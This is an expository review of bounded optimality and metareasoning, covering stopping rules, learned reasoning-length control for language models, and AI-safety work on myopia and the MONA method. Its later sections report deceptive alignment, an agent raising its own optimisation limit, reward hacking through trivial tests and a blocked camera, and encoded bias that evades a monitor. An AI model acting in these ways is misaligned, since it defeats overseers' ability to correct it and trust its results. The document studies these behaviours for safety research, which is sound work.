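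The logarithm is harder to justify when thinking takes time. Finding a one-in-1,024 option takes 128 times as many draws as finding a one-in-eight option, but the information cost rises only from 3 bits to 10. If a patient gets worse with every draw, the harm grows with the number of draws, not its logarithm. Ortega and colleagues say that the exact relation between their information cost and computing time or memory is unknown.

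Someone also has to choose the default and α. If the machine's default were to ventilate half the patients, with α at 10 it would ventilate 65 per cent instead of 31. Ortega and colleagues treat the default as the agent's prior knowledge and α as a measure of its limits. They say no further optimisation is necessary because the random search "simply stops when resources run out". This is a reasonable answer if a deadline interrupts the machine from outside. In an urgent case without a deadline, the machine could go on searching while the patient gets worse, so someone has to decide when it should stop, and choosing α is one way to do that.

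The default could come from experience. The average information cost is lowest when each option's default probability matches how often the agent chooses it. But those frequencies depend on which cases the agent will meet, so the designer again needs the distribution p(E) that bounded optimality takes as given.

The theory also accounts for later consequences in plans of several steps. The agent works backwards from the last step and includes the net value of each later decision in the value of the one before it. The designer still has to specify when the plan ends and how much later rewards count.

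### A rule that the agent would keep

An agent that can rewrite itself might abandon its decision rule. *Other-izing*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the problem of finding a rule that a bounded agent could follow and would keep. It calls the missing rule an "other-izer" because the familiar rules all have faults.

A maximiser must evaluate every option, which no realistic machine can do. A satisficer might accept any policy worth at least 0.95. It would be just as willing to follow a policy worth 0.98 with an added 3 per cent chance of getting nothing, because the combination is still worth about 0.951. It would also accept becoming a maximiser if it expected the maximiser to score at least 0.95. A "meliorizer" changes its policy only for a better one, but becoming a maximiser may count as an improvement.

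Arbital describes the satisficer and the meliorizer as reflectively consistent, because each can approve a successor that follows the same rule. They are not reflectively stable, because they can also approve a successor that follows a different rule. A safety analysis of a satisficer may therefore not apply to its successor.

The Gödel machine is a meliorizer that requires proof before it replaces itself, but its replacement may not require proof. The agent of Ortega and colleagues has an adjustable strength of optimisation, α, and Arbital lists such adjustability as another desirable feature. But as the table shows, the agent's net value rises with α. If α reflects a real hardware limit, the agent can't remove that limit just by preferring a higher α. If a designer has set α low to keep the agent from optimising too hard, the agent would gain by raising it.

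A bounded-optimal program cannot raise its expected utility by changing into another program partway through its run, provided that the programs under comparison include those that rewrite themselves. By definition, none of them has a higher expected utility. But knowing this requires having found the bounded-optimal program, and that program need not contain any rule that it could examine and endorse.

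An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses its whole policy in advance instead of deciding afresh after each observation. More recently, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that it has coherent beliefs and knows everything that follows from them. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and unreviewed working note online by June 2026, reports this theorem and tries to remove the need for such omniscience by using the learning agent of Oesterheld and colleagues.

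According to the note, an agent can overrate a modification because it misjudges the value of its choices, how they fit together, or what its own procedure will do. These errors add up without amplifying one another, so errors of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 can make a modification appear at most 0.04 better than leaving the agent unchanged. The note argues that each error averages out to zero as the agent learns.

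The note also argues that the regress of beliefs about beliefs never starts, because the agent acts on its price for an option without judging that price's accuracy. Protos also acts on unchecked estimates, but the note claims that its agent's prices become accurate in the long run. Even if the proofs are correct, they rest on strong conditions. One version assumes that what the agent does in one situation is statistically independent of what it does in another, and another requires the agent to keep exploring. The result is also an average over unlimited time, so it permits serious early errors. An agent that rewrites itself badly in its first week may lose the learning procedure that would have corrected them.

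## Learning when to stop thinking, 2012 to 2026

The guarantees for agents that trust their own reasoning hold only over unlimited time. In a less ambitious design, the machine keeps its program and learns nothing except when to stop computing and act. Researchers can state this task exactly and solve small cases, so they can measure how close a learned rule comes to the best one.

### Beliefs as states, computations as moves

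In *Selecting Computations*, Nicholas Hay, Stuart Russell, David Tolpin and Solomon Eyal Shimony treat deliberation itself as a Markov decision process. A state s is everything the machine has learned from its computations so far. In each state the machine can run another computation at a cost of c, or stop and take the action that looks best. If μ_i(s) is the expected utility of action i given those results, the value of a state is

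$$V(s)=\max\Big\{\max_i \mu_i(s),\ \max_E\Big[-c+\sum_e p(e\mid s)\,V(s,e)\Big]\Big\},$$

where E is any computation the machine could run next and e is a result it might give. Hansen and Zilberstein's stopping table covers the case of a single algorithm that the machine can only stop or continue. Here the machine also chooses which computation to run.

One of the paper's examples has three actions. Action A is worth 1.5 or −1.5, and action B is worth 1.75 or 0.25, with equal chances in each case. Action C has a known value, say 1. One computation reveals the exact value of A and another reveals that of B, and each reduces the payoff by 0.2. The machine may know that the value of A is high, know that it is low, or not know it yet, and the same is true for B, so there are nine states.

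Backward induction starts from the end, where the machine knows both values and takes the best action. The table covers the four states in which it knows only one value.

| What the machine knows | Value of stopping | Value of checking the other action | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is high | 1.5 | 1.425 | Stop |
| A is low | 1 | 1.175 | Check B |
| B is high | 1.75 | 1.55 | Stop |
| B is low | 1 | 1.05 | Check A |

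At the start, stopping is worth 1. Checking A first is worth (1.5 + 1.175)/2 − 0.2 ≈ 1.14, and checking B first is worth (1.75 + 1.05)/2 − 0.2 = 1.2. The machine should therefore check B first, then check A only if B is low.

If C is worth 0 instead of 1, the order reverses, with checking A first worth 1.05 and checking B first worth 1.01. The order changes when C is worth 0.4, although neither computation reveals anything about C. Learning that B is low is much more useful to a machine that has a decent alternative.

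### How long the best policy computes

As described earlier, the value of perfect information limits only the average number of computations under the optimal policy, so a single run may go on much longer. Suppose a sure option is worth 0.5 and a rival's success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the rival is the better option and each failure halves them, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of successes and failures.

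If each simulation lowers utility by 0.005, the best policy continues until that difference reaches two in either direction, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. But whenever the difference is zero, there is a 4/9 chance that it will be zero again two simulations later (the paper's figure of one third is an error), so no fixed number of simulations is sure to be enough. About one run in 3,300 takes more than 20 simulations, though the probability that a run never ends is zero.

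In other problems there is a firm limit. If the sure option is worth λ and the rival's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, the optimal policy never performs more than

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{c}-3$$

computations. With λ at 0.5 and c at 0.01, the limit is 22. A designer can then work out the whole policy in a time proportional to 1/c², so halving the cost of a computation roughly quadruples the work of finding the best way to use it.

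### Why bandit rules do not fit

By 2012 the strongest Go programs chose their simulations with rules for bandit problems, in which a gambler picks between slot machines with unknown payouts. Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong theory for choosing simulations. A gambler loses money whenever he tries a poor machine, so a good bandit rule avoids options that look bad. But simulating a move that looks bad takes no more computation than simulating any other, and may be the best way to find out that the move is good. Bandit rules also don't determine when to stop simulating, because the gambler never has to stop trying machines and act on what he has learned.

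The example with A, B and C differs in another way from standard bandit problems with discounted payouts. John Gittins proved that the best policy for those problems scores each machine using only that machine's own record, and always plays the machine with the highest score. Such scores cannot produce the reversal between A and B, because only the value of C has changed.

As a practical substitute, the paper proposes a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations but assumes they will all concern the same action. In tests with 25 actions, it did better than the other rules across a wide range of computation costs. The one-step rule stopped early because it soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice. For Go on a small board, the paper uses rougher estimates of the value of information to choose simulations for the program Pachi. With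 10,000 simulations a move, the modified program won 64 per cent of games against Pachi's bandit-based version. It also saved unused simulations for later moves, so the advantage may have come from better choice of simulations, better timing, or both.

### Thinking in the wind

In that theory, each computation has a fixed cost and the world does not change while the agent thinks. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* drops this assumption. Each state combines the agent's place in the world with the exact point its planning program has reached, and thinking is an action during which the world may change. The optimal solution is impractical, as explained earlier, so Lin, Kolobov, Kamar and Horvitz tested one-step estimates instead. Their planner keeps an upper bound on the cost of each action. The agent predicts the benefit of more thinking by assuming that the next improvement in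 a bound will be no larger than the last.

They built four 100-by-100 grid worlds where winds help or hinder an agent on its way to a goal. In one world, the agent's initial rule of thumb had an average cost of 1,089 and a perfect plan had a cost of 104, so metareasoning could cut the cost by a factor of 10.5 at most. The metareasoning agent did better in this world than every fixed amount of planning they tried, even amounts picked with hindsight.

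The metareasoning agent did badly in a world where wind carried it away from the goal while it thought. The best policy was to plan for one to three steps at the start before moving. The metareasoning agent had no record of past improvements on each unfamiliar square, so it had to stop and think, and the wind sometimes pushed it to another unfamiliar square. Looking several steps ahead, the obvious remedy for one-step estimates, made performance worse because prediction errors accumulated.

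### Learning what a computation is worth

The one-step value of a computation is often too low. The value of perfect information, which assumes that the machine could learn everything relevant at once, is usually too high. In *Learning to select computations*, Frederick Callaway, Sayan Gul and colleagues estimate the true value by mixing the two:

$$\widehat{VOC}(c,b)=w_1\,VOI_1(c,b)+w_2\,VPI(b)+w_3\,VPI_{sub}(c,b)-w_4\,\mathrm{cost}(c).$$

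VOI₁ is the one-step benefit before costs, VPI is the value of perfect information, and VPI_sub is the value of perfect information about only the facts that computation c concerns. The first three weights add up to 1, and w₄ can be larger than 1 to allow for the cost of later computations. The machine learns the weights by trying different values on thousands of practice problems.

The mixture can correct the mistake in the earlier example, where the sure option was worth 0.5 and the rival 0.3. The first computation had a one-step benefit of zero, perfect information was worth 0.1, and each computation cost 0.02. With half the weight on each benefit and w₄ at 1, the estimate is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so the machine runs the computation. If the rival's value then rises to 0.45, both benefits are 0.2 and the machine continues. If it falls to 0.15, both are zero and the machine stops. These choices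 match the optimal policy.

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem. In the first, a machine gathered up to 29 pieces of evidence before making a yes-or-no prediction. The learned policy came within 5.2 per cent of the optimum at every cost, and did 20 per cent better than the one-step rule on average. In the second, the machine chose between two and five options:

| Policy | Average value after costs |
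|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 |
| Learned weights | 0.654 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 |
| General-purpose deep learning | 0.58 |
| Always compute to the limit | 0.20 |

The third kind was planning a route through a branching tree. On small trees, the learned policy reached 98.4 per cent of the optimum. On larger trees, it still beat the one-step rule. Nobody knows how close it came to the optimum there, because finding the optimal policy would have taken more than six hours.

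They also counted the time that metareasoning takes, in an imagined emergency where an official has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. Choosing the next weather simulation took a few thousandths of a second, while running one took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Metareasoning therefore added almost no time, and it led to better decisions than spreading the simulations evenly. The count leaves out the training, which took place beforehand. The method also assumes that the machine has an exact model of how each computation will change its beliefs. Such a model was easy to supply for these problems but may not be for others.

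### People, and what counts as a bound

When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, it examined 200 million positions a second and he examined about three. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that people are so selective because they have short lives and brains of fixed power. His example is the Rubik's cube, which a computer can solve from any position in at most 20 moves by using a gigantic table of solutions. The fastest people need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a booklet.

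Resource-rational analysis turns this argument into predictions. A researcher works out the best use of limited thinking for a task and compares it with what people do. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) cites several such studies as evidence that the theory can explain how people divide their mental effort. One reported in 2021 that eye movements during simple choices reflect optimal sampling of information, and another in 2022 that the time people spend on moves in online chess reflects the value of computation. Callaway and colleagues cite evidence that people learn when to think from experience, by repeating what has worked, instead of calculating when to think.

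Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than it seems if the researcher chooses the penalty for each second of thought to fit the behaviour. Nobody can directly observe how large that penalty is for a person, and if the researcher can set it freely, many different stopping times will look optimal.

Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, raise the more basic objection that cognitive scientists don't agree on what the bounds are. A computer's memory and speed are known, but the brain's limits are harder to explain. It has billions of neurons working in parallel, yet a person can't follow two conversations at once. Some psychologists blamed a shortage of metabolic energy, but meta-analyses didn't support that explanation. Musslick and Masís suggest that the limit may be a rational choice. A brain that uses the same neurons for all language learns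 to speak sooner, but it can handle only one conversation at a time.

Practice can also move a bound. People who train on two tasks together learn to represent them separately, and then do both at once more easily. Musslick and Masís write this as

$$B_{t+1}=L(c_t,B_t,E),$$

so the bounds B at the next moment depend on the present bounds, the environment E and what the agent is thinking about now, c_t. Rats do something similar when they give up immediate rewards to learn a task faster.

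The objection doesn't refute bounded optimality, because a researcher could define the machine as the brain at birth, with its capacity to learn, and count everything later as part of its history. But the researcher would then have to weigh years of piano practice against a lifetime of playing, which requires the preferences over whole histories that Horvitz found missing. Also, if researchers can choose the bounds freely, they can describe almost any mistake as optimal.

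### Language models that pay for their tokens

The bounds are much clearer for a language model. It produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every token takes computing time. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, so deciding when to stop thinking means deciding how long the chain should be.

De Sabbata and colleagues trained models to make that decision with a reward based on the value of computation. For a question x with correct answer y, a chain of thought z earns

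$$R=\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,l(z),$$

where π is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, l(z) is the number of tokens in the chain and γ is the price of a token. The model writes four chains for each question. The training keeps those with an above-average reward, adjusts the model to write more like them, and repeats the process five times.

With γ at 0.1, ten extra tokens are worthwhile only if they make the correct answer at least 2.7 times as likely. The second term is the same for all four chains, so it cancels when training compares each reward with the average. Training therefore favours the best of the chains the model wrote, but doesn't test whether the model should have answered at once unless one of the chains is empty.

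They compared the result with ordinary prompting and with STaR, an older training method that keeps any chain leading to a correct answer, whatever its length. The scores are averages over tests of science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Prompting with examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama 3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3B | Value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
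| Llama 8B | Prompting with examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama 8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 8B | Value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |

The margins of error are about 2 points, so the gains in accuracy over STaR could be chance, but the savings in tokens are clear. The evidence that the models learned to match their effort to the question is mixed. The smaller model wrote half as much on easy questions as on hard ones, compared with two-thirds as much under STaR. The larger one wrote 36 per cent less on easy questions, the same as under STaR, so it had learned to write less in general.

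### Which questions deserve more tokens

Later reasoning models write chains of thought thousands of tokens long. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of their training and failures, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the chain and then falls. Models may write a hundred times more than necessary on trivial problems, continue after reaching a correct answer, or discard a correct answer they have been given and start thinking again.

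Long chains of reasoning and wrong answers often occur together. On a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that errors by the model DeepSeek-R1 clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. The length may not have caused the errors, because a hard question can produce both a long response and a wrong answer. Some failures also come from abandoning a line of thought too soon. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong responses contained 418 per cent more switches between lines of thought than correct ones, and 225 per cent more tokens.

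*Think Right* (2025) describes two methods from that year. L1-Max trains a model to keep to a length that the user sets. AdaptThink trains a model to decide whether to think, and encourages it to skip thinking when this doesn't hurt performance. In 2026 several groups tried to make the length penalty depend on the question. A fixed penalty often makes reasoning chains too short, according to *SmartThinker* (2026), which estimates the best length during training and rewards the model for approaching it. *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pushes harder for brevity on easy problems than on hard ones. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) varies the penalty within a chain, sparing uncertain points early and penalising them once the chain is longer than necessary.

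Difficulty is a poor guide to the value of thinking. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that extra thinking matters mainly on questions that a model can solve some of the time, as the value of computation predicts. Suppose more thinking raises the chance of a correct answer from 95 to 97 per cent on an easy question, from 40 to 70 per cent on a harder one, and from 2 to 3 per cent on one the model almost never solves. Only the second gain is likely to be worth the tokens.

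Other methods differ in when they set the amount of reasoning. In *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026), the first token of the model's response selects no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. *OS-Pruner* (2026), a direct successor to the stopping table, leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate rule that can end the chain of reasoning at any point. An early choice takes only one token, but the model makes it before it has any results from working on the problem.

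| Work | Accuracy | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kassenaar and colleagues | 78.2% against 79.6% on MATH500, a set of competition problems | 2,811 tokens against 4,796 |
| *To Think or Not to Think* | Up to 4% higher | 37% shorter |
| *SmartThinker* | Up to 16.6% higher, in relative terms, on the AIME25 mathematics contest | Up to 52.6% shorter |
| *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* | Up to 3.8% higher | Up to 52.9% shorter |
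| Bian and colleagues | Higher | Up to 77% shorter |

The figures with "up to" are best cases from different models and tests, so they don't rank the methods. Together they are good evidence that many reasoning models wrote far more than they needed to. They are weaker evidence about whether any method is close to optimal, because nobody can solve these problems by backward induction to find the optimum for comparison.

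### One budget for many questions

All these methods weigh token use one question at a time. When several questions share a token limit, a method should also consider what the tokens could achieve on the other questions. Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens. The first question is worth 2 points and takes 8,000 tokens, and two later ones are worth 5 points each and take 4,000 and 5,000. A model that works in order scores 2, and one that skips the first question scores 10. The model that works in order makes the same mistake as the program that gave the ward's only ventilator to the first patient to arrive.

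Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested this with mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each exam showed the points for every question and set one limit on reasoning tokens. They gave 50 exams of each length to five open models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, and varied the order and point values of the same questions.

The models mostly worked from top to bottom. In 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the effort it received was −0.48, so later questions got less. The correlation between points and effort was only 0.11, and in 5-question exams it was zero. As exams grew from 5 to 20 questions, the share of questions that the open models seriously attempted fell from 80 to 40 per cent. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the more valuable questions.

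Fan and colleagues didn't test the leading closed models, or models trained to divide a budget, so the failure may not be permanent. Their results still show that a model can be good at solving problems without being good at choosing which ones to work on.

### What learning does to the regress

A trained model produces a token that either continues its chain of reasoning or ends it. No further process evaluates that choice, so the regress ends inside the machine, as it did for the mail sorter. The designer still faces a version of the regress, because somebody has to decide how to set up the training.

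The designer must choose how heavily to penalize computation. De Sabbata and colleagues set this weight, γ, at 0.1 to bring the penalty and the reward to a similar scale. This is convenient for training, but it is unrelated to what a token costs or what a correct answer is worth to the person asking. Someone with an urgent medical question and someone settling a bet would want different amounts of thinking, and training with a single weight doesn't teach a model to make that distinction.

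He must also decide how long to train and how widely to search for good settings. De Sabbata and colleagues expected a fuller search to improve their results but left it for later because they had limited computing power. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe software that automates such searches, including a program that decides when to stop exploring new learning methods and re-examine the best ones. The user still sets a time limit for the software, and Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that existing tools use that time optimally.

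These decisions matter less when the computing used for training is spread over many users. Suppose the training takes as much computing as writing 20 billion tokens, and the model then saves 2,000 tokens per question. The savings equal the computing used for training after 10 million questions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, train only the choice of the first token, and report needing about 2 per cent of the computing that earlier methods used. At that rate, it would take 200,000 questions in this example.

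Reducing the computation needed for training doesn't help if the learned rule fails on problems unlike those in the training set. De Sabbata and colleagues tried their models on a broad test of knowledge that they hadn't trained on. The larger model scored 36.4 per cent to STaR's 40.2, using 28 per cent fewer tokens. The margins of error overlap, so the loss in accuracy may not be real. The smaller model scored slightly higher than STaR. Later results are more encouraging. Kassenaar and colleagues' model used 76 per cent fewer tokens on school arithmetic without retraining. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports the highest accuracy of the methods it compared on graduate-level science questions outside its training data, with responses 51 per cent shorter.

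All of these are still exam questions with known answers, and answering one has no effect on the next. De Sabbata and colleagues name agents that act in complex digital environments as an untested case, where each use of a tool would also need a penalty. A learned rule can't by itself detect when its training is a poor guide to a problem. A designer could add a check for unfamiliar problems, but the check would take computing time and need its own rule for when to run.

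For long tasks, some designers have gone back to explicit metareasoning. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gives an agent a separate part that decides what work to do next. On four benchmarks with three leading models, this design beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, and it kept improving at larger budgets where direct control often levelled off. The paper concludes that as runs grow longer, deciding what to do next "becomes work in its own right". Such an agent has to divide its resources between deciding what to do and doing it, as Horvitz and Breese's machine did in 1990.

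## Agents designed to care only about the near future, 2019 to 2026

On the ward with one ventilator, an agent that learns only from the reward of the current decision does worse than one that plans ahead. Some AI safety researchers nevertheless want to build agents with short-horizon preferences. A system that cares about distant outcomes may have a reason to behave well during training, so that its developers release it and it can pursue other aims later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. It requires giving up something now for influence later, which an agent indifferent to later outcomes has no reason to do.

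*Open Problems with Myopia*, a post online by April 2021, illustrates the idea with a game in which pressing a button gains an agent 1 point in the present episode and loses it 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode presses the button. One that refrains gives up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive system does. The designer therefore wants an agent that reliably presses the button, even though refraining scores better in the long run.

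### Training and reasoning can come apart

The obvious way to get an agent that cares only about the near future is to train it on each episode's reward alone, which is called myopic training. The designer wants myopic cognition, meaning that the agent's own reasoning gives no weight to later effects. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that myopic training may not produce myopic cognition, and says that nobody yet knows precisely what myopic cognition is.

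Training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, whatever the reasons behind it. Suppose one system presses the button because it wants the point. Another presses it because it expects its developers to alter any system that doesn't, and it wants to keep its own aims until it is released. Both earn the same reward in every episode, so training reinforces both equally. They may behave differently once the second system no longer expects correction.

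Far-sighted behaviour can also develop without any hidden aim. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

### Demski's definitions

In 2019 Abram Demski, who later helped to design the auction-based agent, tried to say what makes an agent myopic. In the narrowest sense, which he called absolute myopia, the agent chooses each output to maximise the very next reward. To cover other cases, he gave each decision its own set of weights. If f_n(i) is the weight that decision n gives to reward i, then decision n aims to maximise

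$$\sum_i f_n(i)\,r_i.$$

The agent is myopic if no single set of weights f(i) would work for all its decisions. The earlier agent whose two-year horizon moves forward each year is myopic in this sense.

This definition describes inconsistency over time, which isn't quite what the safety researchers want. It doesn't count an agent with a constant discount factor as myopic, however small the factor is. Yet in the button game, any such agent with a factor below 0.1 presses the button, because it values the 1 point it gains more than the 10 points it will lose.

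In Demski's other account, a myopic agent declines some Pareto improvements among its selves at different times. These are changes that make at least one self better off and none worse off. The agent with the improving wine and a two-year horizon declines one when it waits for ever. Opening the bottle in year 2 would be better for its first two selves and no worse for the others.

The account fits the button game less well. If the agent always presses, the first episode scores 1 point and every later one scores 1 − 10 = −9. If it never presses, every episode scores 0. Switching from always pressing to never pressing gains 9 points for every later episode but loses 1 for the first, so it isn't a Pareto improvement. No other change is either, because the agent has to press in the first episode to keep that episode's point, which takes 10 points from the second, so it has to press in the second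 to bring that score back to −9, and so on. The designer wants the agent that always presses, but that agent declines no Pareto improvement, so it isn't myopic by this account.

Demski also objected that the account based on improvements describes what an agent fails to do, but not what it is trying to do, and that the weights don't rule out self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a system earns reward only for the accuracy of its next forecast, and has to predict whether a bank will fail. A prediction of survival would be right 90 per cent of the time, but a prediction of failure would make depositors panic and so be right 99 per cent of the time. An absolutely myopic forecaster would therefore predict failure and bring down the bank within a single step.

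One suggested repair is to give the agent a goal that concerns only its own output and ignores what the output does to the world. Demski worried that almost any goal about the world can be redescribed in this form. If U measures how well things turn out, one can give each output a the score

$$G(a)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid a].$$

An agent that maximises G has a goal about its present output, but it acts exactly like an agent that maximises U. A designer could exclude G by requiring that the score not depend on the output's consequences. But this requirement restricts how the agent calculates, so the designer can't check that the agent meets it just by watching which outputs it chooses.

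### Why a myopic agent might still refrain

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes several ways an agent that cares only about the present episode might still not press the button.

The agent may expect its predecessor in the previous episode to reason as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it ends up with −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it ends up with 0. It can't change what its predecessor did, but if it treats its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose, refraining looks 9 points better in the present episode alone.

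The agent may also be unsure where it is in the sequence of episodes. Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every episode after the thousandth, instead of from the next one. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is already past the thousandth episode, it expects to lose more than the 1 point it gains by pressing. Similarly, a system that doesn't know whether its developers are still training it might behave deceptively in case they have already released it.

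In a third case the agent has two buttons. The first ends the game and gives the agent 1 point. The second takes 1 point from the agent and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that already exists seems to have no reason to press the second. But it may suspect that it is a simulation, run by its predecessor to decide whether to let it exist, and so it may defer to its predecessor.

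Finally, the agent may be perfectly myopic but have the wrong goal. For example, its only goal in each episode might be to leave the button alone. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic never proves that it is safe. According to the post, such goals are unlikely in practice because they are more complicated than most reasonable training objectives.

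It suggests a deliberately "dumb decision theory" to prevent the other failures. An agent that followed this theory would always defect against copies of itself, never doubt which situation it was in, and never turn itself or a successor into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects, meets most of these requirements but not the last. It scores worse than its rivals on many problems of this kind, so an agent that follows it has a reason to rewrite itself. An agent that cares only about the present episode would rewrite itself only if the change benefited it before the episode ended.

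These arguments concern idealised reasoners and don't show how likely any real system is to reason this way. One commenter on the post argues that the most common methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, already train agents to defect in such games. The commenter excludes methods that select among whole agents instead of adjusting single actions.

### Learners that exploit effects on their own future

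That exception comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in the data it later receives. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting its readers better or by making them more predictable.

Their simplest test with rewards is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

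| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but a learner that always defects averages −0.5 and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the learner was supposed to consider only the current round and defect.

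The basic learner almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated, although neither the rewards nor the discount factor had changed. The replacement step compares learners after some rounds have passed, when those that cooperated earlier are earning more. The effect appeared even with replacement after every round, probably because a learner that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the previous round too, and so starts in a better position.

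Another common method, Q-learning, sometimes failed without any population, learning to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. A Q-learner tends to repeat its previous move, so most of its experience of each move comes from rounds that followed the same move. Cooperating and defecting can then look about equally good. This happened only when Krueger and colleagues chose the starting conditions to encourage it, so it shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

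They also tried to fix this by moving each learner to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation nearly to the level of the basic learner in most settings, and no Q-learner cooperated most of the time. With only ten learners and replacement after every round, cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some cases.

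The remedy failed in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner but also made them change readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the result is little evidence of how large the effect would be on a real news site.

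In the population version of the dilemma, a learner's whole policy was a single number that set its chance of defecting. Such a learner can't plan, so the experiment shows that myopic training can produce far-sighted behaviour, but not that it produces far-sighted reasoning.

People disagree about whether larger systems would start to plan. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) imagines 100 stamp-collecting systems that learn from their results every 10 days. Every 50 days, copies of the best 50 replace the rest, which favours systems that collect more stamps over the whole period. One commenter on the paper objects that this selection would only preserve habits that had led to stamps in the past. Another replies that a system able to plan would outperform systems with those habits and take over. Krueger's experiments can't settle the question, because none of the learners in them could have become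 planners.

### One step at a time, with long-run approval

An agent that cared only about its next reward would be of little use on long tasks. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, try to keep the safety and recover some of the usefulness by having an overseer judge the future on the agent's behalf. Their method is called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. In state s_i the agent learns to choose

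$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\big[r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big],$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the sum of the rewards that actually follow in place of r^A.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to prevent multi-step plans that earn high reward in a way the designer would reject, even if the overseer can't recognise them. They prove that at each step the agent has an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but none to influence later ones. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action.

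In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered the problem poorly, and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it tested the same already sorted list ten times and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on tests it hadn't written.

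In another experiment a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The correct answer matched the applicant's cash flow in 70 per cent of cases and the applicant's nationality in every case. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

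The third experiment used a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data that Farquhar's team released. The agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time with ordinary training, but never with MONA, which led it to do the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that already always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop. This suggests that MONA removes the incentive to cheat, rather than just preventing the agent from discovering how.

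These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism in settings the team designed to encourage cheating, but they don't show that the resulting agents reason myopically. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with a character of its own might pursue a plan that its training doesn't reward. An agent might also take the first step of a harmful plan because that step looks good for other reasons.

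### Moving the trade-off to the overseer

MONA prevents the agent from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. Because of this drawback, the team advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

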